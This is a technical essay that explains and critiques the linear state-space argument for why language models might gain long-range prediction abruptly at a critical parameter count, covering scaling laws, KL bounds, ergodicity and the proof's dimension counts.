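# Why long-range prediction may appear abruptly at a critical model size: the linear-systems explanation

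## Background: abrupt abilities, next-step prediction and linear systems

The linear-systems explanation of emergent abilities is a mathematical argument about why a language model below a certain size might fail at a task that a larger model performs well. Ziemann, Matni and Pappas proposed it in *State space models, emergence, and ergodicity* (2024) for tasks that depend on events far back in a sequence. Their argument concerns linear state-space systems, which are much simpler than language. They argue that a predictor of such a system can need a minimum number of adjustable parameters before its errors stop growing with the length of the sequence.

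As language models get larger, their average error in predicting text falls smoothly. Yet researchers reported that on some tasks, small models scored no better than chance and scores rose sharply once models passed a certain size. The linear-systems proposal addresses this mismatch.

### Next-step prediction and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the tokens before it. Given the words "I really like", such a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and their count, $N$, is the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in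 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

The standard score for this kind of prediction is the cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Look up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words, and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token in the test text and average the results:

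$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. A token the model gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave a 1% probability adds 4.6. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^L$. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent measures of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of general text. "Pretraining loss" below means this average on general text. As Raschka points out, it measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

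Pretraining loss depends on model size in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out the tables that turn tokens into vectors) and fitted a power law:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

The law applies when there is enough training data that it doesn't limit performance. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The formula gives a loss of about 3.9 for a model with 1.5 million parameters and about 2.3 for one with 1.5 billion, so this thousandfold increase in size raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 2% to 10%. The fitted curve has no jumps between these sizes.

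The exact numbers are less reliable than the smoothness of the trend. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the loss approaches zero as $N$ grows, but they acknowledged that it must flatten out above zero because text is never wholly predictable. Later researchers usually add a floor, $L_\infty$, and write $L = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha}$. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for six language models of the Pythia family, leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten.

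Whether the power law is visible also depends on how well the models are trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, could see no law among small models when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings per size. With 256 combinations, they obtained an accurate law from models as small as 4 million parameters. Loss falls smoothly with model size, but not necessarily over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's successive models on a fixed set of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that the reason for the power law is still unsettled. The puzzle remains despite these qualifications, because it requires only that the loss of well-trained models falls without a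 jump as they grow.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Most later work uses this definition. Scores stay near chance up to some critical scale and then rise well above chance, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. Wei and colleagues compared this change to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing. They did not claim that each ability has one fixed critical scale, since better training data, for example, may lower it.

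Three-digit addition is a typical case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If Kaplan and colleagues' law holds at those sizes, the loss falls by only about 18% between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. Accuracy changed far more than the loss, though three data points cannot show whether it jumped at one particular size or rose steadily between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

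Researchers still dispute how much of the abruptness comes from how they score the tasks. Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations for the abruptness. They offered the intuition that a task with $l$ steps of sequential computation might require a number of layers proportional to $l$, so a smaller network would have too few. The linear-systems explanation also involves insufficient capacity, but it counts parameters instead of layers and includes theorems.

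### Linear state-space systems

A linear state-space system describes something that changes step by step under a fixed rule and random disturbance. For example, two rooms might share a thin wall, with each room's temperature measured as its difference from 20 degrees. Every hour, each room keeps 70% of its own value and takes on 30% of its neighbour's. Small random shocks also push both values up or down, but the rooms gain or lose no other heat. The two values together form the state, which contains everything about the present that affects the future.

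In general the state is a list of numbers, $x_t$, and the system obeys two equations:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t$$

The transition matrix $A$ is a fixed square table of numbers that turns the present state into the next one. For the rooms, its rows are $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$. The noise $w_t$ is a new random shock at every step. Someone outside the system sees the observation $y_t$, which is a linear reading of the state, $C x_t$, plus measurement noise $v_t$. A single imprecise thermometer in the first room would give such a reading and leave the second room's temperature hidden.

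The matrix mixes the two room temperatures, but their average and their difference evolve independently. Without shocks, each hour leaves the average unchanged, which is the same as multiplying it by 1, and multiplies the difference by 0.4. These independent patterns are the modes of the system, and the multipliers 1 and 0.4 are the eigenvalues of $A$. Formally, $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ if some nonzero vector $u$ satisfies $Au = \lambda u$. A disturbance along $u$ then changes by the factor $\lambda^k$ over $k$ steps. After five hours, a shock to the average is still at full size, but a shock to the difference has shrunk to about 1% of its original size.

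In larger systems, eigenvalues can be complex numbers. The mode then oscillates, and the magnitude $|\lambda|$ determines whether it grows or decays. Eigenvalues can also repeat. When they do, the motion may not separate completely, because one component can keep adding to another, as a moving object's velocity keeps changing its position.

### One mode with three different eigenvalues

A system with a single number as its state shows what an eigenvalue does to the memory of past shocks. Let $x_0 = 0$ and

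$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + w_t$$

where the shocks are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Applying the rule repeatedly gives $x_t = w_{t-1} + a w_{t-2} + a^2 w_{t-3} + \dots + a^{t-1} w_0$. The variances of independent shocks add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_t) = 1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(t-1)}$$

| Steps $t$ | $a = 0.4$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 10 | 27 |
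| 50 | 1.19 | 50 | about 66,000 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 100 | about 900 million |

With $a = 0.4$, old shocks fade, and the variance settles at $1/(1 - 0.16)$, or about 1.19. With $a = 1$, the process is a random walk, in which every shock since the start still counts in full and the variance equals $t$. With $a = 1.1$, the oldest shocks count the most, and the variance grows exponentially.

A mode is persistent if its eigenvalue has magnitude 1 or more, so that past shocks never fade. Ziemann and colleagues call a system with at least one persistent mode "non-ergodic", a term with a different meaning in probability theory.

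A growing variance does not by itself make the next value harder to predict. A forecaster who knows $a$ and sees $x_t$ predicts $a x_t$, and the only error is the new shock, so the expected squared error is 1 in all three columns. But a forecaster who uses a wrong coefficient $b$ adds $(a-b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t)$ to the expected squared error at that step. The excess error is the average of this addition over the whole sequence, that is, the mean squared gap per step between a learner's prediction and the best possible one.

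If a forecaster has no adjustable parameter and always predicts zero, its added error for $a = 0.4$ settles at $0.16 \times 1.19$, or about 0.19, however long the sequence runs. For $a = 1$, the added error equals $t$, so it reaches 100 after 100 steps and keeps rising. A single adjustable parameter, set equal to $a$, removes the added error in both cases, but without that parameter the error grows without limit only in the second case.

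### Why study a system this simple

Linear systems differ from text, but they are useful to study because the best possible predictor is known exactly. If the state is visible, the best prediction of the next state is $A x_t$. If the state is hidden and the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), the best predictor is the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of the state with each new observation. Researchers can therefore measure how far a learner falls short of the optimum. For language, they can only estimate the lowest achievable loss from fitted curves.

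Linear systems also have a more direct link to language modelling. Ziemann and colleagues point out that linear state-space systems are building blocks in some sequence models, which are an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3. But these models combine many linear recurrences with nonlinear operations, so a theorem about one linear system does not automatically apply to the whole network.

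### The explanation and what it has to show

Ziemann and colleagues released their paper in September 2024 and published it at the Learning for Dynamics & Control conference in June 2025. Their explanation concerns sequences with a long memory, such as a detective story whose ending depends on suspects who appeared in its first pages. If such a sequence behaves like a linear system with persistent modes, a model with too few parameters cannot match all of those modes. Its mistake multiplies a quantity that keeps growing, so its excess error grows without limit as the sequence lengthens. A model with enough parameters can match the modes, and its error stays bounded. The parameter threshold is the number of parameters that separates these two cases. On a long task, a model just below the threshold would look incapable and a model just above it competent. Modes that fade create no such threshold,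 because a mistake about them adds only a limited error.

The first question is whether the theorems hold as Ziemann and colleagues state them, for both visible and hidden states. They also equate long-range prediction with multi-step reasoning, although their theorems concern the error of predicting one step ahead on a long sequence. A parameter count determines only what a network could represent, so whether training finds the good predictor once a network is large enough is a separate question.

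Ziemann and colleagues' claim that the jump occurs in the prediction loss on the task itself may be the hardest of their claims to reconcile with the evidence. On six tasks with abrupt scores, Wei and colleagues found that cross-entropy was already improving among small models whose scores were still near chance. That pattern seems to fit better with the rival view Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal put forward in 2023, that complex abilities can follow from a smooth fall in the loss.

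## How a language model's loss is turned into a linear prediction error

Ziemann and colleagues prove theorems about squared prediction errors in linear systems, but the usual score for a language model is the log-probability it gives to each token. To connect the two, they argue that a model's avoidable loss on a task is at least a constant times a sum of squared errors. If so, the loss grows without limit whenever the errors do. The argument works for models that make Gaussian predictions with bounded variance. It does not carry over to a finite vocabulary, and there is little evidence that text has persistent modes.

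### From loss to squared error

In their setup, a task is a probability distribution $P$ over sequences of $T$ tokens, and a model is another distribution $Q$ over the same sequences. They measure performance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbf{E}_P\left[\ln \frac{P(z_1,\dots,z_T)}{Q(z_1,\dots,z_T)}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{E}_P$ means an average over sequences from the task. The divergence is zero if the model matches the task exactly and positive otherwise. It equals the model's cross-entropy loss minus the lowest achievable loss. For example, if a model's loss is 2.3 nats per token (nats are the units for natural logarithms) and the lowest achievable loss is 1.8, the divergence is 0.5 nats per token.

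Ziemann and colleagues ask whether the divergence per token goes to infinity as sequences get longer, unless the model has more than some critical number of parameters. They divide by the sequence length $T$ because the total divergence usually grows with length. For example, if a model is slightly wrong about a coin's bias, each toss adds the same small amount to the total.

The first step in turning the divergence into a squared error is to assume that each token corresponds one-to-one with an observation $y_t$ of a linear state-space system with Gaussian noise. This relabelling preserves information, so the divergence is the same for the tokens and the observations.

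Next they replace the model, whatever its form, with a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and covariance (the variance of each observation and how much each pair varies together). They state that this replacement never increases the divergence. If that is right, any lower bound on the Gaussian's divergence also applies to the original model's.

The probability of a sequence is the product of its next-step probabilities, so the divergence splits into one term per step. When each observation is a single number, the sum is

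$$d_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{\mathbf{E}\,\delta_t^2}{q_t} + \frac{s_t}{q_t} - 1 - \ln\frac{s_t}{q_t}\right]$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the gap between the model's prediction of $y_t$ and the best possible prediction, $s_t$ is the variance of $y_t$ around the best prediction, and $q_t$ is the variance the model assigns to its prediction. When $q_t = s_t$, only $\delta_t$ raises the model's loss above the minimum.

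Finally, they assume that $q_t$ stays between two fixed positive limits. Call the upper one $M$. The terms without $\delta_t$ never add up to less than zero, so

$$\frac{1}{T}\,d_{KL} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2M}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{E}\,\delta_t^2$$

The average on the right is the excess error. The question about loss is now whether a linear predictor's excess error grows without limit as the sequence lengthens when the parameter count is below some threshold.

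### Why an adversary chooses the system

No minimum number of parameters is needed to predict any one linear system. The rule "predict that the next value equals the present one" has no adjustable parameters, and it is the best possible predictor of a visible random walk. Every other linear system also has a fixed rule that predicts it perfectly, apart from the unavoidable noise. A minimum makes sense only if the learner must handle many different systems, so Ziemann and colleagues let an adversary choose the system from a set. The parameter count then limits how many of these systems a family of models can match.

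In the paper's general formula, the learner picks its model before the adversary picks the system. Taken literally, this would make the task impossible for fixed linear predictors of any size. A learner that picks the coefficient 1 adds no error if the true coefficient is 1, but if the adversary picks −1, the added squared error at step $t$ is $4t$. In the proof of the threshold theorem, the adversary instead picks the system first, and the learner fits its model to that system. A threshold requires this order, which is also closer to practice, since developers train a model after they have the data.

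### Finite vocabularies put a ceiling on the loss

A Gaussian observation can take a continuum of values, but a vocabulary is finite, so the two cannot be matched one-to-one. The natural fix is to let many values share a token, as a thermometer does when it displays whole degrees. But merging values loses information, so the divergence on tokens cannot exceed the divergence on observations. This is the reverse of the inequality needed, because it allows a small loss on tokens even when the error in predicting the observation is huge.

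For example, suppose the observation is a random walk and the only tokens are "above zero" and "zero or below". If we always predict zero, the squared error grows in proportion to $t$. But if we give each token a probability of one half, the loss stays at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

The same ceiling exists for any vocabulary. A model that gives all $V$ tokens equal probability has a loss of exactly $\ln V$ at every position, whatever the task, and needs no adjustable parameters. For 100,000 tokens this is 11.5 nats. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, give vocabulary sizes of 128,000 for Llama 3.1 and 248,000 for Qwen3.5, both openly available model families, so their ceilings are 11.8 and 12.4 nats. A bad model can do worse by giving the correct token almost no probability. But a parameter threshold concerns the best model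 of each size, which is at least as good as a uniform guess, so its loss cannot literally diverge.

Even with a ceiling on the error, the best small model might stay a fixed amount above the lowest achievable loss however long the sequence, while a larger model closes the gap. This is a much weaker claim, because modes that fade also leave lasting gaps. For example, with an eigenvalue of 0.4, a forecaster with no parameters had a permanent excess error of about 0.19. In the linear theory, persistent modes are special because the error they cause grows without bound. Under a ceiling, both kinds of error are finite and differ only in size, so a sudden closing of the gap at a particular model size would need a separate explanation.

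### A wider variance makes the growth logarithmic

Even for continuous observations, the conversion depends heavily on $M$, the upper limit on the predictor's variance. Ziemann and colleagues call this limit a reasonable assumption because the variance could otherwise become arbitrarily large. But a predictor should have a large variance when its errors are likely to be large.

Take again the random walk with shocks of variance 1 and the forecaster who always predicts zero. For the prediction of $x_{t+1}$, the expected squared gap is $t$ and the unavoidable variance is 1. If the forecaster states a variance $q$, the cost of this step is

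$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{t+1}{q} - 1 + \ln q\right]$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is zero when $q = t+1$. The first two terms then cancel, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(t+1)$. With $q$ held at 1, the loss is $t/2$.

| Step $t$ | Cost with $q = 1$ (nats) | Cost with $q = t+1$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 6.9 |

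The widening needs no adjustable parameters, because the rule $q = t+1$ depends only on the position in the sequence. The average loss over $T$ steps is about $\frac{1}{2}(\ln T - 1)$, which diverges as $T$ grows but is only 6.4 nats after a million steps. A growing mode increases the loss faster. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, the best stated variance rises exponentially, and the loss is about 10 nats after 100 steps and rises by 0.095 nats with each further step.

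A language model can widen its predictions this way because it outputs a probability for every token and cross-entropy training penalises overconfidence. Lufkin and colleagues compared the actual loss of four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters with the loss implied by the models' probabilities. On average the actual loss was at most 4% higher, with either 16 tokens or about 100 kilobytes of preceding text. Small models might estimate their uncertainty less accurately, but I see no reason for that estimate to stay under a fixed limit while their errors grow.

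The Gaussian replacement fails for a similar reason. Suppose the next value has mean 0 and variance 1, and a model gives equal weight to two bell curves around 0, one with variance 1 and one with variance 100. The model's density is everywhere at least half the true density, so the divergence is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the model has a variance of 50.5, and its divergence is 1.47 nats. The replacement therefore increases the divergence, which Ziemann and colleagues state cannot happen. The rule they cite holds when the distribution being replaced comes first in the divergence and the other one is Gaussian, but here the model's distribution is being replaced and it comes second. Their bound is safe for models that make Gaussian predictions from the start, but language models do not, because they routinely spread probability over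 several quite different continuations.

### Two meanings of "non-ergodic"

The remaining premise is that language is "non-ergodic". In probability theory, the word usually describes stationary processes, whose probabilities do not depend on the position in the sequence. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, defines a stationary process as ergodic if the frequency of every string settles to a constant that is the same for practically every infinitely long sequence. Picking a coin at random from a bag of differently biased coins and tossing it forever is non-ergodic, because the frequency of heads depends on which coin was picked. Non-ergodic stationary processes are mixtures of ergodic ones, which in this example are the repeated tosses of each coin. Dębowski's example from language is a random library book, in which the frequencies of "bijection" and "fossil"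 depend on the book's topic.

Ziemann and colleagues use the term differently, to mean that the system has at least one persistent mode. A random walk from a fixed start is not stationary, because its variance grows. But the two meanings can overlap. If a random walk has no shocks, starts at a random value and is observed through noise, its eigenvalue is still 1 and the process is a mixture over an unknown constant. A forecaster who always predicts the mean of this process has an excess error no larger than the variance of that constant. For any stationary process with finite variance, always predicting the mean keeps the excess error at or below the variance of the observations, so being a mixture cannot by itself make the error grow without limit.

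The paper's argument for the premise treats the detective story as a single run of a system, in which the words at the beginning differ from those at the end. This is a reason to think that books are not stationary, but it doesn't establish persistent modes. If two connected rooms start at very different temperatures, the distribution of the temperature difference also changes over time, but this mode fades within hours.

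There is some evidence against the book argument, too. Lufkin and colleagues measured how much the preceding text helps predict the next 32 tokens in 500 books and 500 scientific documents. The results were nearly the same a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, which suggests that the text is approximately stationary in this respect. However, the words could change a good deal while their predictability stayed the same. The study also used only about the first 131,000 tokens of each document, so it left out the endings of longer books.

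### Dębowski's persistent facts

Dębowski's research gives a fuller account of long memory in text, starting from a conjecture by Wolfgang Hilberg. Dębowski (2011) recounts in *Excess entropy in natural language* that Hilberg saw about a dozen data points lying close to a straight line and conjectured that the entropy (total unpredictability) of a block of $n$ characters grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. The modern version, Hilberg's hypothesis, allows for a part that grows in proportion to $n$ and says that the remainder grows as $n^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Under this hypothesis, two adjacent passages share more information the longer they are.

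Dębowski's Santa Fe process is a simple source with this property. At the start, someone flips infinitely many coins and writes down the results as a fixed list of facts. Each token then consists of a random number $k$ and the $k$-th fact on the list. Low numbers come up more often, with probability proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha > 1$. Each fact contributes one unpredictable bit, at its first mention. The number of different facts in $t$ tokens grows as $t^{1/\alpha}$, so Hilberg's hypothesis holds with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. The process is stationary, but it is a mixture over all possible lists. Dębowski calls it strongly non-ergodic because identifying the list takes infinitely many independent bits.

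A model with too few parameters behaves differently here than on a random walk. Suppose it has learned the frequency of each number, has memorised the $n$ most common facts and cannot use earlier tokens. Its excess loss is $\ln 2$ nats on each token about a fact it has not memorised. The share of such tokens is roughly proportional to $n^{-(\alpha-1)}$. Its average excess loss therefore never exceeds 0.69 nats per token and falls smoothly as $n$ grows, with no threshold.

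Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, extends this reasoning. He starts from Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank, and derives a power law for the growth of vocabulary, then Hilberg's hypothesis for Santa Fe processes. A version of that hypothesis gives a lower bound on a model's loss. The bound falls as a power of the amount of training data and of the information the model can hold. The loss could still jump while staying above the bound, but nothing in the derivation produces a jump. The predicted exponent for model size fits measurements only loosely. With $\beta = 0.8$, an estimate from text compression, the Santa Fe process gives 0.25, while Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076.

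This research also doesn't establish that language is non-ergodic, even in Dębowski's own sense. In 35 plays by Shakespeare, Dębowski found that the number of distinct word-like strings grew roughly as a power of the text's length, which did not happen after he scrambled the letters. He calls inferring strong non-ergodicity from this result a "weak inductive inference". He also points out that nobody can tell from a single sequence, even an infinite one, whether it came from a mixture. Hilberg's hypothesis doesn't require a mixture, either. *Multiperiodic Processes* (Dębowski, 2023) describes a variant in which each fact may change at random whenever the text mentions it. Old facts then lose their usefulness and the process is ergodic, but the exponent stays the same.

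*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) uses a related idea, but with an unknown grammar instead of unknown facts. It assumes that the slow fall in next-token entropy as the context lengthens comes mainly from uncertainty about the grammar, so this memory is also of the mixture kind.

### How much memory text has

Recent measurements support the claim that text has a long memory. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that in many cases English text keeps getting easier to predict as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters. Lufkin and colleagues estimated that the information shared by adjacent passages grows as a power of passage length, for passages of 64 bytes to about 100 kilobytes. The exponents were 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents.

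In a linear system with a fixed number of modes, the information shared by the past and future does not grow as a power of about 0.6. For a visible random walk, it is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(t+1)$ nats after $t$ steps, which is exactly what the forecaster in the table loses by ignoring the past. If all the modes fade, the shared information stays bounded. If some mode grows, the shared information eventually increases in proportion to $t$. Lufkin and colleagues cite an earlier argument by William Bialek and others that power-law growth rules out any source with a finite number of parameters. If the power law continues indefinitely, no finite number of parameters describes text completely, and larger models can keep improving without crossing a final threshold.

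The closest result to an error that grows with length is in *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025). It proves that a model can capture this shared information only if its stored record of the past grows at least as fast as the information does. A transformer's record grows with every token the model reads, without any extra parameters. In Mamba, an architecture built on state-space recurrences, the record has a fixed size, so longer sequences require a larger model. Chen and colleagues trained both kinds on synthetic Gaussian sequences with power-law memory. As the sequences lengthened to 4,096 tokens, the divergence per token stayed about level for GPT-2-type transformers but rose for small Mamba models. Mamba models are therefore limited by the capacity of their memory rather than by their parameter count as such.

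## Why persistent modes set a minimum number of parameters

A linear predictor's excess error can grow without limit only if the predictor is wrong about a persistent mode. Ziemann and colleagues use this fact to derive a minimum parameter count for systems whose state is visible. Their lower bound holds if we add two technical conditions. The true minimum is usually higher than their formula gives, and it is sharp only in the limit of infinitely long sequences.

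### The theorem

Let the state $x_t$ be a list of $n$ numbers that follows $x_{t+1} = A x_t + w_t$. The learner sees $x_t$ and predicts $B x_t$, where $B$ is a fixed matrix from a family with $d$ adjustable parameters. The family of all $n \times n$ matrices has $n^2$ parameters, the diagonal matrices have $n$, and the multiples of the identity matrix have one. The excess error of $B$ over $T$ steps is

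$$E_T(B) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{E}\,\|(B - A)x_t\|^2$$

Because $B$ stays fixed, the theorem doesn't cover a learner that works out the matrix while it reads the sequence.

An eigenvalue can occur several times, and its multiplicity is the number of times it occurs. Suppose the distinct persistent eigenvalues of $A$ have multiplicities $m_1, m_2, \dots$ The theorem then has two parts:

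1. If $d < \sum m_i^2$, there are matrices $A'$ as close to $A$ as we like for which even the best $B$ in the family has an excess error that goes to infinity with $T$.
2. If $d < \sum m_i^2 - \sum m_i$, the same failure occurs for some matrix $P^{-1}AP$, which has exactly the eigenvalues of $A$ but in different coordinates.

In the first part, the learner doesn't know the system exactly, so its model family has to handle every system in a small neighbourhood. In the second part, the learner may know all the eigenvalues in advance, and the only thing it doesn't know is how the modes combine to produce the values it observes.

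### Why a mismatch on a persistent mode keeps getting more expensive

The two rooms with a thin wall show the mechanism, since their average temperature persists and the difference between them fades. Let each room receive independent shocks of variance 1, and compare two wrong predictors:

- One ignores the wall and predicts that each room keeps 70% of its own value. It is wrong about the average by 0.3 per step, and the average is a random walk. Its added squared error at step $t$ is about $0.09t + 0.11$, which is 9 after 100 steps and 900 after 10,000.
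- The other predicts that both rooms will be at their present average. It handles the average correctly and ignores the difference. Its added error settles at $0.16/0.84$, or about 0.19, and stays there.

Each matrix is wrong in either half or all of its entries, so counting wrong entries wouldn't distinguish them. Long-range prediction depends on whether $B$ acts on the persistent mode in the same way as $A$.

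The general proof starts by separating the modes. A change of basis splits any matrix into a part with growing modes, a part with eigenvalues of magnitude 1 and a part with fading modes (*Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems*, 2018). We can therefore write the state as $x_t = u_t + s_t$, where $u_t$ lies in the persistent subspace (all combinations of the persistent modes) and $s_t$ lies in the fading subspace.

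If a persistent eigenvalue occurs only once, its mode behaves like the single-number systems with $a = 1$ or $a = 1.1$, and unit shocks give $u_t$ a variance of at least $t$ after $t$ steps.

Repeated eigenvalues need more care, because the modes can form a chain in which each component keeps adding to the next. Mathematicians call the matrix of such a chain a Jordan block. With four components and eigenvalue 1, it is

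$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The fourth component is a random walk with variance $t$. The third adds up the values of the fourth, so its variance grows as $t^3/3$. The variances of the second and first grow as $t^5/20$ and $t^7/252$. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) gives the general pattern, in which the size of the largest Jordan block determines the power of $T$ when eigenvalues have magnitude 1.

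These four components largely move together, so some combination of them might vary much less than any one of them does. The proof needs a bound on the combination that varies least. Ziemann and colleagues show that each component has a variance of at least $t$ and then state that the smallest variance in any direction also grows at least in proportion to $t$. That is right, but the constant is smaller, and the smallest variance for this block is about $t/16$.

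Now write $D = B - A$ for the learner's mistake. If $D$ is nonzero anywhere on the persistent subspace, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$\mathbf{E}\,\|D u_t\|^2 \ge c\,t$$

The contribution of the fading part, $\mathbf{E}\,\|D s_t\|^2$, stays below a fixed limit, so it cannot cancel a growing term. The average excess error therefore grows at least in proportion to $T$. If $D$ is zero on the whole persistent subspace, only the fading part contributes and the error stays bounded. So the excess error is bounded exactly when

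$$B u = A u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in the persistent subspace}$$

If $A$ has no persistent modes, every fixed $B$ satisfies this condition and has bounded excess error, even the one that always predicts zero, so there is no minimum number of parameters.

### Why too few parameters cannot match every nearby system

The rest of the proof is a dimension count. Suppose $A$ has one persistent eigenvalue with multiplicity $m$. The adversary can change each of the $m^2$ entries of the corresponding block independently by a small amount. A family with $d$ parameters forms a surface of at most $d$ dimensions in the space of matrices. If $d < m^2$, that surface cannot fill even a small $m^2$-dimensional region, so most of the altered systems have no match in the family, and the excess error diverges for each of them. With several distinct persistent eigenvalues of multiplicities $m_i$, the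 adversary changes each block separately and the dimensions add up to $\sum m_i^2$.

If an eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1, a small change to the matrix could lower that magnitude to 0.999 and make the mode fade. The adversary can avoid this by first multiplying the whole matrix by a number slightly above 1. The magnitudes of all the persistent eigenvalues are then above 1 and stay there under any sufficiently small further change.

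The counting also needs two conditions that are not stated in the theorem. First, the matrix must depend smoothly on the parameters. Otherwise one parameter would always be enough, because a single real number can encode all the entries of a matrix, for instance by interleaving their decimal digits. Second, the family must contain its own limits. Otherwise a smooth curve with one parameter could wind through the space of matrices so densely that it comes arbitrarily close to every matrix while missing most of them. For any given $T$, a learner could then pick a point on the curve close enough to make the error negligible. Ordinary families, such as matrices with certain entries fixed at zero, meet both conditions. With these conditions, the theorem limits smooth and well-behaved ways of using parameters, not the information a parameter could hold in principle.

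The second part of the theorem replaces small changes with changes of coordinates. A change of coordinates leaves a matrix unchanged if it commutes with that matrix. Ziemann and colleagues subtract $m$ dimensions for these changes, which is correct if each eigenvalue has a single Jordan block. In general, the matrices that commute with a given $m \times m$ matrix form a space of between $m$ and $m^2$ dimensions, with $m^2$ reached for multiples of the identity (Afifurrahman and Wicaksono, 2026, *Statistics of Centralizers of Integer Matrices*).

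The second part of the theorem fails for four independent random walks, whose matrix is the $4 \times 4$ identity. The rule "predict no change" has no parameters, and it is optimal in every coordinate system because the identity matrix is the same in all of them. According to the theorem, however, any learner with fewer than $16 - 4 = 12$ parameters must fail in some coordinate system. The first part still holds, because small changes to the identity matrix produce different systems.

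### What exactly the theorem counts

Ziemann and colleagues also give an informal version, in which a successful learner needs at least as many parameters as the square of the number of persistent eigenvalues. They add in a footnote that this is the worst case. The formal bounds for a system with four persistent modes depend on how often the eigenvalues repeat:

| Persistent eigenvalues | First part, $\sum m_i^2$ | Second part, $\sum m_i^2 - \sum m_i$ |
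|---|---|---|
| One, with multiplicity 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Two, each with multiplicity 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Four distinct | 4 | 0 |

From this difference they conclude that learning is drastically harder when the matrix has one large Jordan block than when it is diagonalizable. The formula doesn't quite support that comparison, since the identity matrix is diagonal and also gets a count of 16. The relevant difference is between repeated and distinct eigenvalues, and even that comes from the method of proof.

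The formal theorem also gives only a lower bound on the number of parameters. The informal version adds that success is possible once the count exceeds the threshold, but no count can guarantee this on its own, because the parameters may be in the wrong place. For example, a learner of a seven-dimensional system could adjust 48 of the 49 entries of its matrix, with the first entry fixed at zero. If the first component of the state is a random walk independent of the rest, this learner's error diverges.

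### A sharper count

The condition for bounded error gives a better count, which Ziemann and colleagues do not give. In a seven-dimensional system with four persistent modes, suppose the adversary can make any small change to the system's matrix, producing $A'$. To keep the error bounded, $B$ must agree with $A'$ on four independent directions. Agreement in each direction means matching seven numbers, so $B$ must satisfy $4 \times 7 = 28$ equations.

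Of the 28 numbers, 16 describe how the state moves within the persistent subspace, as in the original theorem. The other 12 give the position of that subspace, since each of its four directions can tilt slightly towards each of the three fading ones. The original proof leaves out these 12 because its adversary never tilts the subspace.

A suitable family with 28 parameters is enough. It encodes the position of the persistent subspace and the motion within it, and predicts zero for the remaining three directions. In general, with $p$ persistent modes in an $n$-dimensional state, $p \times n$ parameters are enough to match every nearby system.

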